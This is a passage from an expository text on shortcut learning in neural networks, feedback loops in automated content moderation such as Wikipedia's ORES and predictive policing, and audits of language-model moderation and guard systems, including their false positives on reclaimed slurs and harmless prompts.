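A cue can crowd out a better feature without memorisation. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a network trained on new examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise. The network was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch procedure.

The label in their model depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither input predicts the label by itself, just as no single word did in Schwartz and Stanovsky's toy dataset of phrases such as "not bad". A third input is the cue, which usually matches the label, and the rest are noise.

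Early in training, the network's weights for both the cue and the XOR rule grow exponentially. The cue's weights get a large head start because the cue correlates with the label on its own, whereas the two XOR inputs are useful only together. Once the cue predicts most labels correctly, the errors shrink and the XOR weights grow much more slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network ends up almost always right when the cue matches the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. This happens even with about as much training data as the network would need to learn the XOR rule without the cue.

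The theorem covers two-layer networks whose inputs are each +1 or −1, and it describes what happens as the number of inputs grows. It also requires the share of misleading examples to shrink towards zero as inputs are added. Real datasets usually contain a fixed share of such examples, and in that case the outcome can be better.

For a fixed share *λ*, LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed an idealised network with a single unit. The cue's contribution settles at ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), which is again 2.94 when *λ* is 5%. The XOR weight then grows at a rate of

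2*λ*(1 − *λ*) × ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*)

until it overtakes the cue. The first factor equals 0.095 when *λ* is 5%, the same number as in the table above. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it catches up after about 18 units of training time. When only 1% of examples mislead, it takes about 59 units. A cue that is right 99% of the time therefore delays the true feature about three times as long as one that is right 95% of the time.

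### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

Several of these proofs use the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, which makes learning much easier to analyse. Mathematicians can break the kernel down into eigenfunctions, patterns of scores across the dataset that the network learns independently of each other. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then when 1% of the error on the faster pattern remains, about 63% of the error on the slower one remains.

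In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied which patterns a network learns first when most of the data shares a cue. They assumed a linear network trained with squared error and examples that form roughly bell-shaped clusters. Patterns aligned with the largest clusters had the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns a cue first if most of the examples share it.

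These patterns also keep more influence after training has finished. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's pattern has a size of

*π* / (*σ*² + *π*)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data and *σ*² is the spread within clusters. With a spread of 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With a spread of 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98. The imbalance matters only if examples within a cluster vary, as they do in real data.

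This result limits what gradient starvation can explain. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed penalising very large scores, which raised test accuracy on the coloured digits to 68.4%. Lim and colleagues showed that as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the solution it would have reached with squared error. That solution can still favour the cue, so preventing overconfidence does not remove every reason a network learns a shortcut.

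Lim and colleagues also found that, in a standard image network, shortcut labels aligned more closely with the leading patterns than the true labels did. But they had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so their method produced some of this agreement.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, express the head start as a simple condition. If a share *α* of the examples follow the cue, the network learns the cue first when

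cue strength × (2*α* − 1) > strength of the true feature

At *α* = 0.95 the factor is 0.9, the same as the ratio of the initial pushes in the logistic regression (0.45 to 0.5). The cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the true feature. At *α* = 0.75, it has to be twice as strong. The condition applies to very wide networks early in training. Fazla and Hashemi don't strictly define "strength", so nobody can measure it directly from a real dataset.

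### When the data cannot decide

In the 95% example, the 50 misleading comments favour the true feature over the easier cue. Without them, both would fit the data equally well. Researchers call a task underspecified when many models do equally well on the data and the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The two hypothetical classifiers described earlier, one responding to a name and the other to abuse, come close to this, with 98% accuracy each.

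Suppose the cue and the true feature, both coded as +1 or −1, match the label in every training comment. The score then depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 2 and 1 fit as well as weights of 1 and 2. Each comment changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed throughout training. If the cue's weight starts at 0.5 and the true feature's at −0.5, they can end at 2 and 1. Swapping the starting values swaps the final weights.

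Both models give identical scores on held-out comments from the same source. But when a harmless comment contains the name, the first model gives it a 73% probability of being abusive and the second gives it 27%. At a threshold of 50%, only the first model would flag it. The random starting point is the only cause of this difference.

Availability can determine more systematically which feature a model relies on. If both weights start at zero and the true feature is coded as +0.1 or −0.1, the cue supplies about 99% of the score after training. This happens even in a linear model because the task in this case has no single best solution. Paren notes that simplicity bias can do harm when a task is underspecified and the simpler feature does not carry over to the conditions of use.

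### Whether the true feature is missing or underweighted

A network that relies on a cue may have learned other features too. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the network could learn the XOR rule once a large enough share of examples was misleading. It also kept the cue, with some units specialised in the rule and others in the cue. The two researchers call this evidence preliminary, but it agrees with an earlier study by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, which also found the two features in separate parts of the network.

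When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the shapes from the coloured digits and left only reversed colours, the ordinary network and the one with the penalty were both right 9.4% of the time, so both had learned colour. The network with the penalty did much better on complete images because it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour. With enough data, ordinary training can sometimes find the better feature. In Paren's puzzles with two competing features, both types of network learned to use the better one in every setting with at least 80,000 examples.

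The theories of starvation are compatible with the evidence that networks learn both features, because starvation mostly slows learning. A network trained for long enough on data that regularly includes examples where the cue misleads may well learn the true feature but give it too little weight. If the cue is almost always right, or if the network memorises the exceptions, it may hardly learn the true feature at all. This affects repair, because retraining only the last layer can give more weight to a feature the network already represents but cannot create a missing one.

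## What changes when a system learns from live data

A fixed set of training comments limits how strong a cue can be. On a running platform, however, new comments keep arriving, and the system's own decisions help determine which of them become training examples.

### Updating, retraining and standing still

Systems can learn from live data in several ways. In periodic retraining, engineers train a new version of the model on recent labels and test it before replacing the old one. In continual updating, software adjusts the model's weights whenever new labels come in, so a bad batch of labels can alter the model before anybody has checked the result.

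A frozen model doesn't learn, but its error rate can still change because the posts change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that any guarantee attached to a threshold assumes that later inputs resemble the ones used to choose it. When that stops being true, engineers can retrain the model, or keep the model and choose a new threshold.

Changes in a model's input can be hard to detect from its output. The detection company Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on English Wikipedia as AI-generated in late 2025, and 15 or 16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer editor who worked on the estimate, said the fall might be due to a new rule against such articles or to language models improving faster than the detectors.

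The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) advises retraining models regularly because spam, hate speech and misinformation keep changing. Retraining keeps a model current, but the model also learns whatever patterns the new labels contain.

### Where live labels come from

A platform can get new labels from user reports, moderators' decisions and appeals. The Trust & Safety Professional Association considers trained moderators the most reliable source, since they know the policy best. Users often don't know exactly what the rules forbid, and some report innocent people to harass them. A model that treats every report as a violation therefore learns what people report, which may include unpopular opinions or unfamiliar dialects.

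Moderators label only the posts that reach them, and the model's own score often determines which posts those are. In TSPA's general description of the risk, a biased system ranks some kind of content as likely to break the rules, moderators see more of it, and the extra labels can strengthen the same bias in the next version.

Appeals correct a label only when somebody objects. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts by each of two groups, 30% of the authors in one group appeal compared with 10% in the other, and every appeal succeeds. The next training set will still contain 700 harmless posts labelled as violations from the first group and 900 from the second. The model could then learn to treat the second group's language as a sign of abuse simply because its members appeal less. (A chatbot trained on its users' ratings likewise depends on who bothers to respond.)

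### Posts that nobody reviews

Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. An employer, for example, finds out how well someone does the job only after hiring them. In moderation, most posts have no reliable label because nobody reviews them.

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can estimate how many unsafe posts go unlabelled. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) counted 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels between March and December 2025, or about one label for every 96 posts. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), people read 1,000 randomly chosen posts and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky's service had labelled only six of the 27, all automatically. The 2.7% estimate is rough because 27 is a small number, but a training set that counted every unlabelled post as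 clean would have mislabelled the other 21.

Missing labels do less damage if reviewers check the same share of every group's posts, because each group's recorded rate is then too low by the same factor. Unequal shares distort the comparison between groups.

### Two groups with the same violation rate

Suppose two groups each write 100,000 posts, and 1% of each group's posts break the rules. Reviewers check a random 4% of the first group's posts and a random 2% of the second's.

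| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts reviewed | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations found | 40 | 20 |
| Found per post reviewed | 1% | 1% |
| Found per post written | 0.04% | 0.02% |

A model that counts unreviewed posts as clean learns the figures in the last row, so it estimates that the first group is twice as risky. The platform then uses this estimate to allocate its next 6,000 reviews.

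If it divides the reviews in proportion to estimated risk, the first group gets 4,000 again and the second gets 2,000. Reviewers find about 40 and 20 violations, and retraining appears to confirm the estimate. If the platform instead sends all 6,000 reviews to the group that seems riskier, they find 60 violations there and none in the other group. With the same behaviour in each round, the totals grow like this:

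| Violations found so far | Reviews in proportion | All reviews to the riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 40 and 20 (ratio 2) | 40 and 20 (ratio 2) |
| After round 2 | 80 and 40 (ratio 2) | 100 and 20 (ratio 5) |
| After round 3 | 120 and 60 (ratio 2) | 160 and 20 (ratio 8) |

Allocating reviews proportionally preserves the original mistake, and concentrating them makes it worse, even though every label is correct and neither group has changed its behaviour.

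Dividing the violations found by the number of posts reviewed gives the correct violation rate in the first round, 1% for both groups, because the reviewers chose posts at random within each group. If they had reviewed only the posts with the highest scores, the rate would partly reflect how the model scored posts. Once reviewers stop checking the second group, they can't calculate a current rate for it.

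### How small differences run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same problem for software that decides where to send police. In its model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area, and the proportion of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens. Each day an officer draws a ball, returns it and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

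If both areas have the same crime rate, the proportion eventually settles at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With 40 and 20 balls at the start, as in the moderation example, the first colour's final share averages two-thirds and falls between 54% and 78% in about 95% of cases. However long the system runs, it never learns that the crime rates are equal, whereas an officer who chose areas at random eventually would.

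Even a slight difference in rates grows into a large difference in scrutiny. Ensign and colleagues proved that with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends the officer almost exclusively to the area with 11%. The same happens with proportional reviews. If the second group's true violation rate is 1.1% rather than 1%, and the platform retrains only on the latest round, the second group gets more reviews than the first after eight rounds and 98% of all reviews after 50.

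Police also learn about crime from residents, whose reports do not depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues included these reports with an adjustable weight. Their formula gives the following results for areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%:

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to the 10% area |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| All | 48%, the correct share |

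Some independent information helps a lot here, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. User reports on a platform may not meet that assumption. If people report one group's posts more readily than another's, giving the reports more weight replaces one distortion with another.

### When retraining stops changing the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model's predictions affect the data it later learns from. For example, a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

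Each retraining chooses the weights with the lowest average loss on the data that results from using the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on the data it produces.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Let *x* be +1 for one category of people and −1 for another. The model predicts that an outcome has probability ½ + *θx*, and the true probability is

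½ + *μx* + *εθx*

where *μ* is the real difference between the categories and *ε* is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable value of *θ* is *μ*/(1 − *ε*), whereas the optimal one is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

With *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.2, the outcome occurs for 60% of one category and 40% of the other before anyone uses a model. As the model is retrained, *θ* goes from 0.1 to 0.12 to 0.124, approaching the stable value of 0.125. The stable model predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, and both predictions are correct, but the model itself has widened the gap. The optimal model predicts 66.7% for the first category when the true figure is 63.3%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 instead of 0.2344), because exaggerating the difference makes people more predictable. A model's score in use can therefore improve because the model is changing behaviour.

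Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues requires a loss that curves strongly enough around a single minimum, and data that doesn't react too much to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that these conditions severely limit where the guarantee applies, and that without them a single stable model may not exist. It proves another guarantee for learning algorithms with low regret, meaning that their total loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This guarantee holds however the predictions affect the data.

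But stability is not evidence that the recorded labels are right. In the moderation example, the false estimate that one group is twice as risky is stable when each group's share of reviews is proportional to its estimated risk. Retraining produces the same estimate, and the recorded data contain no error that would reveal that it is false.

### Wikipedia's edit-quality models

Wikipedia is an unusually well-documented case because its engineers publish their code, training data and discussions with users. Volunteers do most of the moderation, usually by reverting an edit, which restores the earlier version of a page. From the mid-2010s, a service called ORES helped them by estimating how likely each edit was to be damaging. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) estimate in *ORES* that a reasonably good model can cut the number of edits volunteers have to check by 90%, while still catching almost all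 of the most blatant vandalism.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) reports that ORES's damage models learned from edits that volunteers had labelled for the purpose, and from edits by established editors that the engineers assumed were good. The models did not learn from reverts, some of which their own scores had prompted. The labelling page hid who had made each edit so that volunteers would not mark down newcomers or anonymous editors. The assumed-good edits were riskier, since a model could learn from them that established editors do no harm.

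Soon after ORES launched, users complained that it was too hard on anonymous editors. Halfaker and Geiger describe how the team rescored the same edits after changing only the information about the editor. When every edit appeared to come from an anonymous or new editor, the original linear model called nearly all of them damaging, while a newer model built from decision trees could still separate good edits from bad ones. This makes sense because a linear model adds the same amount for anonymity to every edit's score, whereas trees can learn to count it only when certain other evidence is present. Even after the change of model, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a bias against unregistered editors, and a smaller one against registered editors who had not created a user page.

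Volunteers also found errors the engineers might never have noticed. On Italian Wikipedia, they collected edits the model had wrongly flagged and began sorting them by theme within hours. One theme was corrections to the verb "to have". "Ha" means "has" in Italian, but English-speaking vandals type it as laughter. The engineers had therefore put it on a list of informal words shared across languages. The team removed "ha" from the Italian list and kept "hahaha". The pattern came from this handwritten list rather than from a correlation in Italian edits.

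On Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer noticed after a year that a model for rating articles relied too much on links to categories. Removing this feature slightly lowered the model's test scores, but editors found that its ratings matched their own judgment better.

### What a flag does to the next label

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether ORES changed what moderators did. On 23 language editions, a tool called RCFilters flagged edits that scored above certain thresholds. The researchers compared edits just above a threshold with edits just below it. These edits had almost the same score, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold was probably due to the flag.

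For all editors together, the "maybe damaging" flag raised the chance of a revert from about 6% to 17%. The effect depended on who had made the edit:

| Estimated chance of a revert | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging": unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging": registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Maybe damaging": registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
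| "Maybe damaging": registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| "Likely damaging": unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging": registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, flags narrowed the gap between unregistered and registered editors from 18 percentage points to about 6. At the lower threshold, they widened the gap between editors without a user page and those with one from about 2 points to 11. So a biased model can make moderation more equal between some groups and less equal between others, depending on what moderators would have done without it.

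If a later model used these reverts as labels, an edit just above the lower threshold would be about three times as likely to be labeled bad as a nearly identical edit just below it. That would be a problem only if many of the extra reverts were mistakes, and there is some evidence that they were not. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the share of reverts of unregistered editors that a third person undid fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81%. This evidence is weak, because the measure misses mistaken reverts that nobody undid.

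### Wikipedia's newer automation

Some newer models do learn from reverts. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes one for Wikidata, the structured database that supports Wikipedia. Its creators acknowledge that crowdsourced labels can contain bias and noise, so they filter the data and try to reduce bias against anonymous users. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model covering 47 languages and reports that it was more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of contributors.

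Wikipedia also has a tool, Automoderator, that reverts edits automatically. In September 2024 it used a language-independent revert-risk model, according to a planning note on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's public task tracker. A separate notice there announces an option to use a multilingual model instead, which the developers expect to revert more edits with a lower false positive rate.

In another task on Wikimedia Phabricator, developers estimate Automoderator's false positive rate at about 1% by counting the reverts that another user undoes. But many small Wikipedias have few active administrators or patrollers, according to the planning note on Phabricator. With fewer people to undo mistaken reverts, the tool could appear most accurate where it gets the least scrutiny. If later models then counted Automoderator's uncontested reverts as proof of damage, this would create a feedback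 loop in which they learn from its uncorrected mistakes. These tasks don't show that this has happened, but it is a risk to check for.

On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's program called PatruBOT quickly produced bad reverts because it used ORES to revert every edit that scored above a threshold set far too low. Editors reviewed its mistakes together and agreed to stop it, and an administrator blocked its account. Its replacement used a higher threshold.

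Prevention can also remove the evidence needed to judge a system, because a bot that never gets an account makes no edits for anyone to label. Since September 2025, eight large Wikipedias have used hCaptcha, an outside bot-detection service, for account creation and certain edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Better detecting bots and replacing our CAPTCHA* (2026) reports a 31% reduction in the rate at which accounts covered by the service were later blocked. The foundation takes this as a sign of success but calls the system's effectiveness inherently difficult to measure.

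### Manipulation through reports

Most distortions in live labels arise without bad intent, but people can also create them deliberately. TSPA describes Instagram users who said scammers used mass false reports to get their accounts suspended, in the hope of taking over the accounts or usernames.

If a coordinated group reports enough harmless posts containing some phrase, a model trained with those reports as labels will learn to treat the phrase as a sign of abuse, just as it would from raters who misread a dialect. It may then flag posts by people the group never targeted, even after the campaign has ended.

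Having moderators check each report before it becomes a label prevents the simplest version of this. But reports still influence which posts moderators read, so a reporting campaign can make them find more violations in the targeted group by making them look there more often. If unreviewed posts are counted as clean in training, the model will again overestimate that group's risk, even if every moderator's decision was correct.

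Attackers can also weaken a useful pattern. In an example from TSPA, spammers publish many good posts containing a word that the model associates with spam, which makes the word less informative. Systems that rely on ratings instead of reports have similar problems. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used simulated ratings to examine X's programme for adding notes to misleading posts, counting both helpful notes that went unpublished and unhelpful ones that appeared. Because the ratings were simulated, the study does not establish how often anyone exploits such weaknesses.

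### Documented links and suspected loops

Demonstrating a complete feedback loop requires evidence that a model's output changed the labels, that a later model trained on those labels, and that the unintended pattern grew stronger as a result. The Wikipedia experiment provides good evidence of the first step but not of the other two, because ORES did not train on the reverts that its flags caused.

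The best-known evidence from policing is a simulation. In work that Ensign and colleagues build on, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing product, to historical records from Oakland and an artificial population of likely drug users. In the simulation, the algorithm kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the assumed pattern of drug use. This is strong evidence that the algorithm can produce a feedback loop under those conditions, but the researchers did not observe one in actual policing in Oakland.

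Large platforms train on production data. Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to refine its models. In 2020, when it was still called Facebook, it announced the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer, which tunes hate speech classifiers using signals from live content instead of relying only on a fixed dataset. Either practice could create a runaway feedback loop, depending on how the company chooses posts for review and whether its models treat unreviewed posts as clean.

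## Language models as moderators

The feedback loops in the previous section occur only when a model learns from a platform's own decisions. A language model that is given the platform's rule in words does not need those decisions as training data, so it might avoid the loops. It might also avoid the skewed samples and mistaken labels from which an ordinary classifier learns unintended patterns.

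### A policy in the prompt

For moderation, a language model's prompt (the text it receives before it answers) contains the rule, the post and a yes-or-no question. The model then gives a score to every possible next word. Google's ShieldGemma, a language model built for moderation, derives its verdict from the scores for "Yes" and "No". If these are *a* and *b*, the probability of a violation is essentially

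*p* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

When the policy changes, an ordinary classifier needs new labels and retraining, but a language model only needs a new prompt. The prompt is part of the model's input, so changing it changes *a* and *b* while the weights stay the same.

Guard models are language models trained or prompted to judge whether a text is safe. Many combine further training on labelled examples with a policy in the prompt.

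The hope is that a model given the rule will no longer have to infer it from examples. For example, a prompt can state that the platform prohibits attacks on gay people but allows anything else written about them.

But the model still has to interpret the rule. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, has a hate category for content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of personal characteristics. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) points out that, read faithfully, this does not cover members of a group who use a reclaimed slur among themselves. But if slurs appear mostly in attacks in the model's training text, a slur may raise the hate score even when the rule does not cover its use.

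A prompt's wording can also affect the outcome in ways unrelated to the policy. Chance and Chang cite earlier experiments in which capitalisation, punctuation and the order of examples in a prompt changed how well language models classified text. A fuller policy may not help either. When Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, gave ShieldGemma several safety rules in one combined instruction, it returned low-confidence scores for every text.

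Changing the rule is a good way to find out whether a model applies it. If the model does, its answers should change for the posts that the new wording affects and stay the same for the rest. If the model relies instead on associations it learned earlier, the change may have little effect or may move all the scores in the same direction.

### An audit with reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs suit this test because the same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship. Chance and Chang used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) and the b-word (for women). At least five members of the community concerned had annotated each post, and a majority vote decided whether it counted as reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% were reclaimed.

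The audit covered four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2. Chance and Chang paired each with a general-purpose model (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama) and used Perspective, an older toxicity service, as a baseline.

They asked the general models directly whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Most of the moderation systems cannot answer that question, so the researchers converted whatever the systems did return:

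| System | What it returned | When it counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| The four general models | A label and a reason | The label was "derogatory" |
| Omni-Moderation | Reportedly the same | The label was "derogatory" |
| ShieldGemma | Probability of breaking a hate speech policy | Above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | "Safe", or "unsafe" with a category | "Unsafe" |
| WildGuard | Whether the text is a harmful request | "Yes" |
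| Perspective | A score for attacks on identity | Above 0.7 |

To measure agreement with the community's majority, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

For all three slurs together, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. If a model labels half the posts as reclaimed, a κ of 0.30 means it agrees with the majority on 65% of them. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the f-word, it was low, and whether it was positive or negative depended on the model family. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance, and only Llama 3.1 had a positive κ, at 0.04.

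With "reclaimed" as the class to find, GPT-4o had the best F1 score of the general models and did slightly better than Omni-Moderation. Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored within 0.01 of each other, ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, and Perspective was near the bottom. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. After Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that.

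WildGuard had the worst result, with an F1 score of zero and an accuracy of 37%. It was slightly more likely to flag a friendly use of a slur than a hostile one. It flagged every reclaimed post, and since about 41% of the posts were derogatory, its accuracy implies that it flagged roughly 90% of those.

### What the comparison can support

Chance and Chang conclude that being built for moderation explains little about how a system handles reclaimed slurs. This conclusion is weaker than the individual results because of how the audit converted the systems' outputs. WildGuard's makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, and these posts are not requests. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs, so the model may be applying its rule correctly when it flags a post containing the n-word, but the audit counts this as an error if the use was reclaimed.

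The conversion matters less for Llama Guard 3, which put almost everything it flagged in the hate category. If it had flagged reclaimed posts for sexual or violent content instead, those flags would not have shown how it treats the slur. It used largely the same categories for reclaimed and derogatory posts.

Two of the pairs also have problems. The paper describes Omni-Moderation both as a system that returns scores and as one that writes out labels and reasons, so it is unclear what the results under its name measure. The paper also calls WildLlama the base model of WildGuard, but *TRACE*, a benchmark discussed below, describes WildGuard as built on a Mistral model.

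A more basic difficulty is that the annotators and the models answered different questions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, but the first prompt given to the general models did not mention the author. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the models lacking this information rather than from a wrong association, although a platform's moderation system often lacks it too.

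The test used few posts and models from around 2024, so the exact rankings are weak evidence about newer systems. But WildGuard flagged every post containing reclaimed language, which is too consistent to be an accident of a small sample.

### What definitions changed

Chance and Chang then repeated the test with a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". For ShieldGemma, they added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language was not a violation. They excluded Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard because the outputs of those models did not vary with the prompt.

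F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. When Gemma 2 changed a label, the new label was right more often than wrong for all three slurs. Llama 3.1 and WildLlama mostly changed correct labels to incorrect ones.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still below the F1 of about 0.74 that labelling every post as reclaimed would give (precision 0.59, recall 1). A model can therefore raise its score on these posts just by flagging less. On average, the new sentence lowered the probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the probability fell almost equally, by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

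Chance and Chang interpret this as a general lowering of scores without any improvement in judgment. That fits the results for the n-word and the b-word, but most of the overall difference must then come from the f-word, where the sentence may have worked roughly as intended.

The models also had to choose which of eight contexts the slur appeared in, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a reply to abuse. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

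| Correct context | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23% | 30% |
| WildLlama | 28% | 5% |

WildLlama's performance collapsed because, when its prompt included the definitions, it used only three of the eight contexts for all posts. Gemma 2 improved overall, but its score on posts with the b-word fell from 41% to 23%.

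Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more consistently than their labels. References to emoji, hashtags and power relations mostly gave way to the definitions' own wording, for both labels. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. The word counts show that a model can write a fluent explanation in the policy's terms for either label, though Chance and Chang acknowledge that such counts cannot show how deeply a model reasons.

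The longer prompt also told the general models to assume that the author belonged to the community, and described the models as experts in sociolinguistics instead of moderation assistants. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the definitions. If the assumption about the author accounted for most of the improvement, adding definitions alone would help a platform less than these results suggest.

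### Filters on AI-generated text

Companies also use moderation systems to check what their chatbots and writing tools produce. A filter that treats identity words as signs of harm can block a harmless story about a gay couple or a disabled child. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, using seven datasets, two of which they built from films and television. They tested Perspective and four services aimed at generative AI: those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud, and a version of Llama Guard hosted by OctoAI.

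They looked only at texts that nobody should block. For each group *i*, they divided the false positive rate on texts related to that group by the rate on the whole dataset:

suppression of group *i* = FPR*ᵢ* / FPR

If a service wrongly blocks 4% of harmless texts about disability and 2% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 2. Like the equality difference in the Wikipedia study, the ratio compares groups and does not measure how much a service blocks overall. It also leaves out violations that the service misses.

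Seven of the nine groups had higher rates than the dataset as a whole, with slight variation between services. The seven were men, women, white people, non-white people, LGBT people, non-Christians and disabled people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. Most groups can be above average at once because texts that mention no group lower the average. The results for men and white people suggest that naming an identity can raise a score even when the group is not a common target of abuse.

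The services flagged texts about different groups for different reasons. They flagged texts about disability as self-harm or health-related, texts about LGBT and straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christians as hateful or violent. If some of the health flags came from Google's service, they may have marked the text's subject rather than any harm in it. The 2025 audit of commercial services had the same problem. A self-harm flag on a harmless text about disability is harder to explain that way.

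Proebsting and colleagues found that moderation services wrongly blocked AI-generated text less often than the short posts researchers traditionally use for such tests. The services were still likely to block violence from television and films that was acceptable by ordinary standards, such as material rated PG-13.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

The question "How can I not bomb the test at school?" contains a word that often appears in dangerous requests, but the person asking only wants to pass an exam. XSTest, a public test set from 2024, contains many harmless prompts of this kind along with unsafe ones. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compared their new guard model, LR-Guard, with earlier models on it:

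| Guard model | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| GradSafe | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| RLShield (Llama 2) | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| RLShield (Llama 3.1) | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Islam and colleagues give both error rates only for the last two models, which are their own. The other figures are calculated from the precision and recall they list, assuming every model was tested on the same mix of prompts.

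These are good results for a test full of misleading words, and they are evidence against the view that language models only react to vocabulary. But a low false positive rate is not enough on its own. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged the fewest harmless prompts in the table but missed one unsafe prompt in five. The test has also been public for two years, so developers have had time to build models that do well on it.

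Results on a broader benchmark are less favourable. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. PolyGuard-8B, the best at judging prompts, wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe prompts and missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones. The safe prompts came from real conversations and were not chosen for alarming words. The error rates are not directly comparable with those on XSTest, because many of the unsafe prompts were deliberately disguised and the correct labels came mostly from a vote of three language models.

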